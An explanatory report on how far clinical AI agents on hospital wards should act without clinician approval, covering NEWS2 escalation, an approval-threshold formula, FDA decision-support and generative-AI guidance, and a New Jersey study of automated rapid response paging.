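# How far clinical AI agents should act beyond alerting, and who is accountable for their actions

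## What clinical AI agents do on hospital wards and in emergency departments

A clinical AI agent is software that is given a clinical goal and chooses and carries out several steps to reach it, such as reading a patient's chart, sending messages or preparing orders. Older hospital software mostly just sends alerts, which tell a clinician something about a patient and leave every further step to the clinician. Newer products can also summon a team to the bedside, prepare treatment orders and write parts of the medical record. Hospitals that adopt them have to decide which steps the software may take alone, which need a clinician's approval, and who is accountable for each one. These decisions particularly affect nurses because they usually receive the software's output first.

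Decisions are hardest when a patient on a ward gets worse quickly, because time is short, information is incomplete, and several people have to act in the right order. Hospitals had a routine for this long before AI agents existed, and new software takes over parts of it.

### How staff notice and treat a deteriorating patient

The routine starts when a nurse measures the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs and enters them in the chart. An early warning score combines these readings, sometimes with laboratory results and other chart data, into a number that estimates the risk of sudden decline. A widely known example is the British National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2). The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets duties for each range of the score.

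| NEWS2 score | Minimum observations | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Staff continue routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 from a single vital sign | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, which reviews the case |
| 5–6 | Every hour | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests urgent assessment by staff skilled in acute illness |
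| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse informs a senior doctor at once; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and staff consider a move to intensive or high-dependency care |

The nurse has real discretion at scores of 1 to 4 and very little from 5 upwards.

Many hospitals also have a rapid response team, critical care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient may be deteriorating. PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019), a primer on an American patient-safety website, lists the usual grounds for calling one, including a heart rate above 140 or below 40 a minute, a systolic blood pressure below 90, and an oxygen saturation that stays under 90% despite extra oxygen. Any staff member may call, and serious concern about the patient is reason enough, even without an abnormal reading. Chen, Bellomo and Hillman (2010), in *Triggers for emergency team activation*,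 found that staff concern, usually the bedside nurse's, was the most common reason for a call.

When the team arrives, it examines the patient, and a physician or another authorised clinician orders tests and treatment. Nurses carry out many of those orders. Someone also has to keep the clinical timeline, a dated and timed record of what happened to the patient and what each member of staff did.

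Delay often begins before anyone calls the rapid response team. According to *Implementation evaluation of an evidence-informed hospital inpatient nursing framework (HIRAID® Inpatient)*, the protocol for an Australian trial, objective signs of decline are present for many hours before up to 80% of rapid response calls. Limitations in early warning scores contribute to the delay. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that common scores have a discrimination of 0.62 to 0.78. Discrimination is the probability that a score ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The scores often detect fewer than a quarter of events, partly because vital signs and laboratory results reach the record late or irregularly. An agent that reads the same record has to work with the same late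 and irregular data.

Calling a rapid response team promptly does not guarantee a better outcome. The best evidence in PSNet's summary indicates that rapid response systems slightly reduce unexpected cardiac arrests on wards but do not change overall hospital mortality. Underuse of the teams may partly explain this limited benefit, which is one argument for letting software call them.

### Where software enters the chain

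Software can join this chain at four points, the most familiar of which is the alert. Between January 2021 and November 2022, four general medicine units at one American academic hospital used alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, a risk score in the records system of the software company Epic. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, the alert started a shared routine for nurses and physicians, who still decided what to do (*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*).

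Software can also notify the rapid response team directly. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, used the same index at 11 hospitals and added automated notifications to the team. In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers attribute lower mortality to the whole programme, including staff education.

Agents draft orders later in the care process, when someone has to choose tests and treatment. Oracle, which sells a records system, describes an agent that analyses the conversation between physician and patient, picks out the orders the physician mentions, and fills in the details from earlier orders and the hospital's preferences. The system then holds the orders for the physician to review and approve. An order held this way is called a pended order, and it has no effect until an authorised clinician signs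 it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, treats preparing a group of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

AI tools also help clinicians write the patient record. In March 2026 Houston Methodist became the first organisation to use Epic's AI charting tool for bedside nursing, and by August 11 health systems were using it for that purpose, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Oracle offers software that drafts emergency and inpatient notes for clinicians to edit and sign. Writing a note from a conversation is easier than timing every drug and intervention during an emergency, so these products only partly show how well software could keep a full clinical timeline.

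### What separates an agent from a rule, a score or a chatbot

Vendors and researchers use the word "agent" for very different things. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, dealt with this by ignoring the label and examining behaviour. Their scoping review, a type of study that maps the research on a topic without pooling its results, looked for three operational features:

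- The software carries out a sequence of more than one action towards a goal.
- Information that arrives while the software is running changes what it does next. A change in the wording of a reply does not count.
- Depending on the case, the software uses an outside tool or information source, changes something in its surroundings, or hands the work to someone else. A lookup or handoff that happens the same way every time does not count.

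A fixed rule that pages a doctor whenever a score reaches 7 takes one action and stops, so it lacks a sequence of actions. A risk score only produces a number. A chatbot may hold a long conversation and advise the patient to see a doctor, but this is not a handoff unless the system routes the case to someone. One emergency triage system in the review had all three features in simulation. When it detected a threat to the patient, it stopped its interview and sent the case to a clinician-led assessment. A delirium prediction system made up of several AI "agents" did not qualify, because it retrieved evidence for every patient regardless of the case.

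Where to draw the line between agents and other software is a matter of choice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, count a system as an agent if it has any one of four properties: steps that build on earlier outputs, case-by-case use of tools, memory across steps, or coordination between several modules. They too exclude static predictions and single answers to single questions. But a program that only keeps track of earlier steps would meet their definition and fail the stricter test. The stricter test is closer to what a hospital needs to know because it checks whether the software does anything beyond producing text.

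Neither definition measures how dangerous a system is. El Arab and colleagues say that their features do not indicate autonomy or safety, and simple branching rules can satisfy the requirement that new information change the next step. A rule that pages a critical care team may have larger consequences than an agent that reads forty documents and writes a summary. A hospital therefore has to set permissions based on each action rather than on how "agentic" a product is.

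### What researchers have tested

El Arab and colleagues searched five databases, most recently on 10 September 2026, for peer-reviewed reports in English that were explicitly connected to nursing. They found 847 records and kept 28 reports, 23 of them published in 2026. Thirteen reports had all three features, 11 lacked at least one, and four gave too little information to decide.

Of the 13, four cover robots that researchers tested without nurses or patients, two cover education, two cover systems that give information to patients, and three cover clinical systems that ran on past data or invented cases. Only two evaluated live work between nurses and AI, one in outpatient reception and the other in telephone calls before procedures, and neither involved a deteriorating inpatient. The review therefore offers almost no direct evidence about agents in use during the emergencies described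 above.

It also found no empirical study of accountability or redress after an AI error. No study had compared ways of assigning accountability, or evaluated how an organisation investigates such an error and puts things right for the patient. Individual hospitals may well have procedures that no one has studied. The review's counts are somewhat uncertain because several reports share authors or platforms, the reviewers did not register their protocol in advance, and they did not calculate how often they agreed before discussing their classifications. Fixing these problems would be unlikely to add many live evaluations to the two it found.

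### How far hospitals let agents act

Published trials lag behind what hospitals install, so interviews are a useful supplement. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, implement or use healthcare AI. They found that systems labelled "agentic" rarely act alone in clinical settings. Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". This was partly because the systems sometimes invent facts or give different answers to the same question, and partly because of regulation and liability. One participant said that a surgeon may distrust a tool because the surgeon remains "on the hook" for the result.

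Participants saw agents working well in documentation, billing and scheduling, where mistakes seemed less serious and people could correct them. They still wanted this work reviewed, because an error in a patient's history can stay in the record and mislead clinicians later. They considered autonomous diagnosis and real-time intervention in acute settings out of reach.

The interviews are good evidence about why oversight persists but weaker evidence about ward practice. The sample included only one identified nurse, a nurse practitioner, and leaned towards academic centres and people with technical backgrounds. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, before most of the deployments mentioned here.

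Those later deployments add less autonomy than their publicity suggests. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes "autonomous" agents at two American health systems. On inpatient wards, Advocate Health's agent summarises the chart for a pharmacist who is verifying medication orders. ECU Health's agents summarise charts for nurses who arrange transfers and for case managers who plan discharges. Staff read these summaries and make the decisions themselves. ECU Health reports saving about 20 hours of chart review a week, but HLTH attributes the saving to the transfer summaries, while Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) attributes it to the discharge summaries. Some of Advocate's other agents go further and automate parts of infusion scheduling and messages to patients.

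Limits on AI agents are loosening faster outside the hospital ward. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a voice agent had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds in a pilot, and that the institute was extending it to all eight of its locations. In Utah, a chatbot called Doctronic handles prescription renewals under a state waiver. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce confirmed in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that by July the company expected to drop that step soon, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked officials to halt the programme.

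The interview study's main finding still seems right for wards and emergency departments at the end of 2026, with one exception. The clearest case of inpatient software acting before a clinician approves is the automated call to a rapid response team, which a risk score with a threshold can make without being an agent. More capable software is coming. Early adopters now have Epic's platform for building agents without writing code, and its wide release is due in 2027.

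### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

People often say that someone is "responsible" for an AI system when they mean one of four things. Authority is permission to take or approve an action. Responsibility for a task is the job of getting it done. Accountability is the duty to explain an action to an employer, a licensing board, a patient or a court, and to accept the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm.

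Suppose a patient's NEWS2 score reaches 7 during the night. The nurse is responsible for monitoring the patient and has the authority to call for help, but may not have the authority to order a drug. If the call goes out late, the nurse may have to explain the delay to a manager, even if the patient recovers fully. Liability arises only if the patient is harmed and the law requires someone, possibly the hospital, to pay. Now suppose the hospital assigns an agent to watch the scores and authorises it to page the team. The agent cannot face a licensing board or pay compensation. Those burdens remain with people and organisations, and the hospital still has to settle who bears each one.

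El Arab and colleagues similarly distinguish between carrying out a task, having authority over the decision and being accountable for it. A nurse's signature at the end of an automated process proves that a checkpoint exists, but not that the nurse had the information, time or practical means to stop a mistake. They worry that nurses could remain answerable for output they cannot control, though they do not claim that a study has demonstrated this.

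The worry seems realistic. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" in which developers call their products just tools, the organisations that install them point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians carry the liability. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a critical report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups with nurses, Wells and Park (2026) conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

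## Sorting actions by who must approve them

A hospital can supply part of that missing guidance by listing each action an agent could take, who has to approve it and when. Each entry has to name a single action. An entry for "sepsis management" would cover reading the chart, warning the nurse, paging a team, drafting an antibiotic order and starting fluids, and no single approval rule suits all of these.

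Four classes cover the possibilities:

- Inform only: the agent tells a clinician what it has found, and the clinician takes every further step.
- Act after prior approval: the agent prepares the action and a clinician with the right authority must accept it, as with a pended order.
- Act with later review: the agent acts at once, and a named clinician checks the action afterwards and reverses it if it was wrong.
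- Never act: the hospital gives the agent no technical means of taking the action, so nobody can wave it through on a busy night.

The agent changes nothing in either the inform-only or the never-act class, but the hospital might move an action out of the inform-only class if it had better evidence or a better way of checking. An action belongs in the never-act class when even a very accurate agent should not take it, because it removes a safeguard or because the decision belongs to the patient or a particular clinician.

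### Five questions, in order

A nurse, a physician and a pharmacist who know the ward can place most actions by working through five questions together.

1. How bad is a wrong action? The group should picture the patient whom the mistake would hurt most. Half a litre of fluid does little harm to most adults and can be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys. If the worst plausible result is a few wasted minutes, later review is a candidate. If the result could be death or lasting injury, the group starts from prior approval. If the action removes a safeguard, it goes straight into the never-act class.

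2. Can anyone undo it? The practical test is whether staff could restore the patient's earlier position before harm sets in. They can cancel a page or delete a draft note, but they cannot take back an injected dose. Someone also has to notice the mistake. An instruction to check a patient less often is easy to reverse on paper, yet it removes the very readings that would show it was wrong.

3. What does waiting cost? If the answer is "almost nothing", prior approval is cheap and there is little reason to skip it. If both delay and error are dangerous, the hospital should speed up the approval before it considers removing it. The agent can page the approver and lay out the relevant results while the nurse prepares the patient.

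4. Can the recipient check the action in the time available? The recipient is usually a nurse, who needs the relevant information, the training to judge it and the authority to refuse. Without all of these, prior approval exists in name only. The hospital can then send the request to someone better placed, cut the action down to a part that the nurse can check, or fall back to inform only.

5. How many people does it commit? A reminder takes a minute of one nurse's time, while a rapid response call pulls several critical care staff away from other patients. The group should count patients as well, because an agent that watches 300 beds can repeat one mistake across many of them before anyone reviews the first. A cap helps here: after a set number of calls in an hour, for example, each further call could need the charge nurse's approval.

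The answers combine roughly as follows.

| Pattern of answers | Class |
|---|---|
| The action removes a safeguard, or the decision belongs to a particular person | Never act |
| A wrong action is serious and nobody can check it in time | Inform only |
| A wrong action is serious or irreversible, and a qualified person can check it in time | Act after prior approval |
| A wrong action is mild and reversible, and waiting is costly | Act with later review, with a cap if it commits many people |
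| A wrong action is mild and reversible, and waiting costs little | Act after prior approval if the agent is often wrong; otherwise act with later review |

One proposal would let an agent page the rapid response team when a patient's NEWS2 score reaches 7. A false activation wastes the team's time but rarely injures the patient, and staff can cancel it. Waiting may be dangerous. A nurse at the bedside could check the readings within a minute, but at night may be busy with another patient. The proposal therefore fits later review, with a cap on the number of pages because each one commits several people.

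### A threshold for acting without approval

That example was fairly easy because most of the answers pointed the same way. When they conflict, a short calculation shows how to weigh them. It needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is right.
- b is the benefit lost by waiting for approval when the action is right.
- c is the harm of a wrong action.
- r is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer would catch.

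Now compare acting at once with waiting for approval. If the action is right, acting at once saves the benefit that delay would have destroyed, so its average gain is p·b. If the action is wrong, acting at once causes harm c. Waiting prevents that harm only when the reviewer catches the mistake, because the other wrong actions go ahead anyway, just later. The extra harm from acting at once is therefore (1−p)·r·c on average, and acting at once is better when

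p·b > (1−p)·r·c

Adding p·r·c to both sides gives p·(b + rc) > rc. The threshold is therefore

p = rc / (b + rc)

The agent should act at once above this value and wait below it. The table shows worked examples for a rapid response call and a fluid bolus (a rapid infusion meant to raise blood pressure) in a patient whose body cannot clear the extra fluid.

| Action | b | c | r | Threshold for p |
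|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team call | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/11, about 9% |
| Team call | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5/10.5, about 5% |
| Fluid bolus | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10/15, about 67% |
| Fluid bolus | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5/10, or 50% |

The values are illustrative, and a hospital would have to choose its own. With a perfect reviewer, the agent may call the team at once even if ten calls in eleven are unnecessary. It may give the bolus at once only if it is right at least twice as often as it is wrong. Only the ratio of c to b affects the result, so clinicians do not need to put an absolute number on either and can ask how many needless calls they would accept to avoid one late call.

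The effect of r is less intuitive. When the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the threshold falls because approval is less useful, even though the agent is no more accurate. If the reviewer catches nothing, the threshold is zero and waiting for approval only adds delay.

The formula compares acting now with acting later and leaves out the option of not acting, so it does not imply that a hospital with poor reviewers should let its agents act without approval. Suppose a correct bolus is worth 6 if given at once and 1 if delayed, and the agent is right 55% of the time. With r = 0.5, the agent is above the 50% threshold. Acting at once yields 0.55 × 6 − 0.45 × 10 = −1.2 on average, and waiting for approval yields 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.5 × 10 = −1.7. Acting at once is better than waiting, but both are worse than not giving the bolus.

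An agent should therefore act without approval only if p also exceeds c/(B + c), where B is the whole benefit of a correct action. In this example, that threshold is 62.5%. Otherwise, the action should be reviewed first, and if it would do more harm than good even with approval, the agent should only inform.

### What the calculation leaves out

The threshold so far leaves out the reviewer's time. A nurse who handles dozens of requests in a shift has less time for patients. If t is the value of the extra staff time that prior approval takes compared with later review, the threshold falls to (rc − t)/(b + rc). With t = 1 and a perfect reviewer, the threshold for the bolus drops from 67% to 60%. Reviewers also sometimes reject correct actions, which further reduces the value of prior approval.

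Correlated errors are a bigger problem. If the chart contains the wrong weight, an agent may calculate the wrong dose, and a nurse who checks it against the same chart will probably agree. A reviewer may have a good overall catch rate and still miss nearly all mistakes of this kind. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors clinicians catch in practice, and a hospital should not assume that r is near 1.

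Errors can also cluster across patients. A faulty software update might trigger twenty false calls in an evening, and their combined harm would be more than twenty times the harm of one, because the team could miss a real emergency. If c for a call rises from 1 to 10 because the team is busy, the threshold with a perfect reviewer rises from 9% to 50%. A fixed permission that is sensible when the team has little to do may therefore be wrong when it is busy.

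Finally, p has to come from measured results on similar patients. A program's displayed confidence can be used instead only if the hospital has checked it against what happened. An overall average can also mislead, since an agent might be right about fluids for nearly all patients but wrong for most of those on dialysis. In that case the hospital should put dialysis patients and other patients in different classes.

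### When decision support counts as a medical device

American hospitals also have to consider which products the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices. The FDA does not specify who on a ward must approve an action, but its reasoning helps with the five questions, particularly the one about checking.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The agency explains how it reads them in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The full text is in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy. In plainer words, the criteria are:

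1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

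Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. It does so because a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no prompt appeared.

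The move matters because the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that fails the third criterion by offering only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. Urgent software fails the fourth criterion, so this policy does not cover it. For example, the FDA would not enforce the requirements against a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, but it would oversee the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it would not enforce them against software that estimates mortality 90 days after a lung transplant, but it would oversee software that makes predictions from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

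Most deterioration and sepsis alarms are regulated as devices. The FDA's list of devices includes any software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. It also includes software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, which in the FDA's view fails all four criteria. The FDA counts hourly readings as a "pattern", but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate encounters. A score built on observations every four to six hours might pass the first criterion, but an urgent alarm based on that score would still fail the third and fourth.

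Drafting tools often do not count as devices. Standard order sets for admission to critical care need not be devices if a professional chooses from them and can review their basis. The same applies to software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. By the same reasoning, a program that directed a nurse to give one particular bolus immediately would probably be a device.

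An alert may therefore be a regulated device even though software that assembles a group of orders may not be. A hospital that took "not a device" to mean "safe to automate" would make serious mistakes in setting permissions.

The fourth criterion is more useful to hospitals because the FDA counts registered nurses and licensed practical nurses as health professionals. If a product is meant for nurses, they must be able to understand the basis for its recommendations. The agency recommends that the software identify its inputs, flag missing or unexpected data, and show how its logic applies to the individual patient, starting with the details that matter most to the decision. A hospital can use the same list to test whether a nurse's approval would be a real check.

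The status of software that writes the clinical timeline is less settled. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has treated some documentation tools as administrative support, but that its view of the full range of such tools is unclear.

### The FDA's scale of activity and consequence

The January guidance mainly covers software that advises. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), which also covers software that may act. The agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI by then, but most did not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

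The FDA states on the web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in how the agency regulates. The agency also leaves open whether the paper's ideas fit within its existing legal powers.

The FDA suggests grading each software function in two ways. One grade is for the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The other is for activity, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels:

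- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

Actions generally carry more risk than information, but the harm a mistake could cause can matter more than how much the software does. The FDA contrasts software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat with software that starts an order set for thrombolysis, treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, in a stroke patient. The antibiotic carries less risk even with similar supervision, because a mistaken prescription for a sore throat usually does little harm, while thrombolysis can kill a patient whose stroke is caused by bleeding.

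The threshold formula accounts for the harm of delay, which the FDA's grades for activity and consequence do not capture. In this example, suppose delay and a mistake each cause 1 unit of harm for the antibiotic, while for thrombolysis delay causes 10 and a mistake causes 100. With a perfect reviewer, the accuracy thresholds are 50% for the antibiotic and 91% for thrombolysis. Thrombolysis requires far more accuracy, as the FDA's grading implies, but delay is also ten times as harmful. The FDA's grades help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but a hospital also has to consider what happens to the patient during the wait.

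The FDA's distinction between directive and non-directive information is useful for the inform-only class. The messages "The score has risen from 4 to 7" and "Call the team now" both leave the decision to the nurse, but the second is much harder to ignore. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggests that directiveness is a matter of degree. The law firm adds that a conversation may start with general information and become more directive. A hospital that permits an agent only to inform should therefore review how the agent words its messages.

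The FDA's approach counts both too much and too little escalation as harm. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of software that sends everyone to the emergency department. False activations on a ward are the same kind of error, so a vendor's results are incomplete if they include only the number of deteriorating patients its agent found.

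The FDA proposes testing whether an agent plans within safe limits, recognises when a tool has failed, and stops for a human check before an irreversible action. It also describes "shadow deployment", in which a product runs during real care but its output does not affect patients. This gives hospitals a practical way to estimate p. The agent records when it would have called the team or given fluid, and clinicians later judge whether those actions would have been right. A shadow trial cannot measure r, because nobody is reviewing live requests under pressure.

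### How people replied, and what the FDA has done since

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grading does not settle whether a given function is a device at all. The FDA also does not specify how much evidence each combination of activity and consequence would require, or how the combinations relate to its existing low-, moderate- and high-risk device classes.

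*GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that more than 500 comments arrived. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, care providers and device companies.

One of the more detailed comments came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports grading by independence and consequence but says the FDA has not given companies or its own reviewers a consistent way to assign the grades. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also warns against sharp cutoffs between categories, because companies might design products to stay just inside a category instead of reducing risk.

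The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but these points are sound and also apply to a hospital's approval classes. A vendor could divide one risky action into several harmless-looking steps that each qualify for later review. A hospital can guard against this by giving the whole sequence the class of its most consequential step. The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider clinical urgency and the qualifications of any human reviewer, which would bring the agency's grading closer to the questions hospitals face.

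According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for p, since a developer can test its product on far more cases than a single ward can. It is less persuasive for r, which depends partly on staffing, training and the number of requests that reach each nurse, all of which the hospital controls. Who pays after a patient is harmed is a separate legal question.

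Another FDA idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product reaches the market in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make the division of work more pressing. Innolitics, which helps companies bring medical software to market, supports this because it would be cheaper for manufacturers and give the regulator more information. More of the evidence about a product's mistakes would also come from its use on patients. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians and health care institutions should share the monitoring. If hospitals take on much of it, nurses will probably do some of the work, and hospitals should count that time before they give an agent permission to act.

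On 1 October, the FDA placed draft guidance on generative AI among its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency intends to use feedback from the discussion to inform future guidance. Covington warned in August that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later. Until then, hospitals that install agents have to set their own permissions.

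### Eleven actions sorted

The table applies the five questions to common ward and emergency actions. The placements are judgements that assume an adult patient, a nurse within reach and an authorised clinician who can respond quickly. A small hospital with no doctor in the building at night might place some actions differently. Local law and professional rules may also require approval where the table does not.

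| Proposed action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the nurse that a patient's score has risen, and show the readings behind it | Inform only | The nurse can compare the readings with the patient, and nothing else changes |
| Advise a move to intensive care | Inform only | The move commits a scarce bed and several teams, and it depends on facts that may not be in the chart |
| Ask the nurse to repeat observations early | Act with later review | A mistake costs a few minutes, and the nurse can decline; a cap prevents overload |
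| Page the rapid response team at a preset score | Act with later review | Delay can be dangerous and staff can cancel the call; a cap protects the team's other patients |
| Add monitor readings and infusion pump times to the clinical timeline | Act with later review | Exact times are hard to recover later, and a nurse can correct entries that the agent marks as unconfirmed |
| Prepare an order set for suspected sepsis | Act after prior approval | Drafting saves time, but the orders include drugs that could harm the wrong patient |
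| Start a fluid bolus | Act after prior approval | Staff cannot quickly remove the fluid, and it can seriously harm a patient who cannot clear it |
| Start thrombolysis for a stroke | Act after prior approval, by a clinician qualified to treat stroke | A mistake can cause fatal bleeding; because delay is also harmful, the agent should page the approver at once |
| Reduce how often staff observe a patient | Act after prior approval | Fewer readings make a mistake harder to notice, and waiting for approval costs little |
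| Cancel a rapid response call that a member of staff made | Never act | Staff concern is a valid reason to call even when the readings look normal |
| Delete or overwrite a confirmed entry in the clinical timeline | Never act | It could destroy evidence of what happened, and a dated correction does the same job safely |

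## Calling the rapid response team automatically

The sorting above lets an agent page the rapid response team first and have the page reviewed later, because a late call usually does more harm than an unnecessary one. Hospitals can check that assumption against more than a decade of research on deterioration alerts. The effect of an alert depends heavily on who receives it.

### Four routes for a high-risk signal

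When a patient's score crosses a threshold, the software can send the signal by one of four routes.

| Who receives the signal | Who can stop the call | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The bedside or charge nurse | The nurse, who decides whether the patient needs the team | One busy person can hold everything up |
| The nurse and physician together | Both of them, if they agree on another plan; either can still call | Each may assume that the other is dealing with it |
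| A remote nurse who screens the chart first | The remote nurse, before the ward hears anything | The remote nurse cannot see the patient |
| The rapid response team | Nobody before the page goes out, except through rules set in advance | Every false alarm reaches the team |

A charge nurse with a full ward can unintentionally stop a call by never getting to the page. The team then does not come, just as if the nurse had examined the patient and found nothing wrong.

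A direct page removes that risk. Some hospitals then require the team to attend, while others let its members look at the chart and decide whether to go.

### The New Jersey study

RWJBarnabas Health sends the signal directly to the rapid response team. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues evaluated its programme at 11 New Jersey hospitals and published their findings in *NEJM AI* in July 2026.

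The programme uses the Epic Deterioration Index. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the index as a statistical model that predicts the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or death. Because calls are among those outcomes, a high score partly means that staff called the team for similar patients in the past.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the New Jersey version uses 31 items in the record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. If the score is above 60, it sends a notification to the team's phones. It does not send one if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a team call or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules stop some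 calls without a clinician looking at the patient.

The study had a staggered before-and-after design. The group tried the system at its main academic hospital, refined it there, and then quickly extended it to its other ten hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The researchers compared high-risk patients, those who scored above 60, before and after the change, 23,132 patients in all.

| Outcome among high-risk patients | Before | After |
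|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Had a rapid response evaluation | 25.3% | 37.5% |

After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

For every 1,000 high-risk patients, the rapid response team evaluated about 122 more in the later period than in the earlier one (375 instead of 253), and 45 fewer died (186 instead of 231). The difference in deaths is unadjusted, so it may partly reflect healthier patients in the later period.

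The adjusted result gives a more cautious estimate of about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so the earlier odds were 0.231/0.769, or 0.300. An 18% reduction brings them to 0.246, which corresponds to a death rate of 0.246/1.246, or 19.8%, compared with 23.1% before.

### Whether the calls alone could save that many patients

The 122 additional evaluations are unlikely to explain all 33 fewer deaths. If the extra patients had the same risk of death as other high-risk patients before the change, about 28 of them would have died without an evaluation. Even if the team had saved all 28, that would not account for 33 deaths.

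The calls may also have helped by getting the team to the other 253 patients earlier, and the extra patients may have been sicker than average. Still, no team saves everyone it visits, so something else probably contributed.

Several parts of the programme could explain the benefit. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, told Rutgers Health that it was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Staff received training, and the record system displayed its own alerts on the wards. Most high-risk patients never had a team evaluation, even after the change, but their nurses and physicians may have watched them more closely.

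The before-and-after comparison may also reflect causes outside the programme, since deaths might have been falling anyway. Staggered starts help, because an unrelated improvement is unlikely to arrive at each hospital just as its system goes live. But ten hospitals joined in quick succession, which leaves less time to compare hospitals that have the system with those still waiting for it.

The group of high-risk patients could also have changed. If trained nurses measured vital signs more often, the software would have had more chances to catch a brief rise above 60 in patients who were not very ill. Including those patients would lower the group's death rate even if no one was saved. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

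The number of intensive care transfers did not rise significantly, which is reassuring for a hospital that worries about beds. But this does not show that the team prevented any particular transfer, so Pennic goes too far in writing that it proves early evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers.
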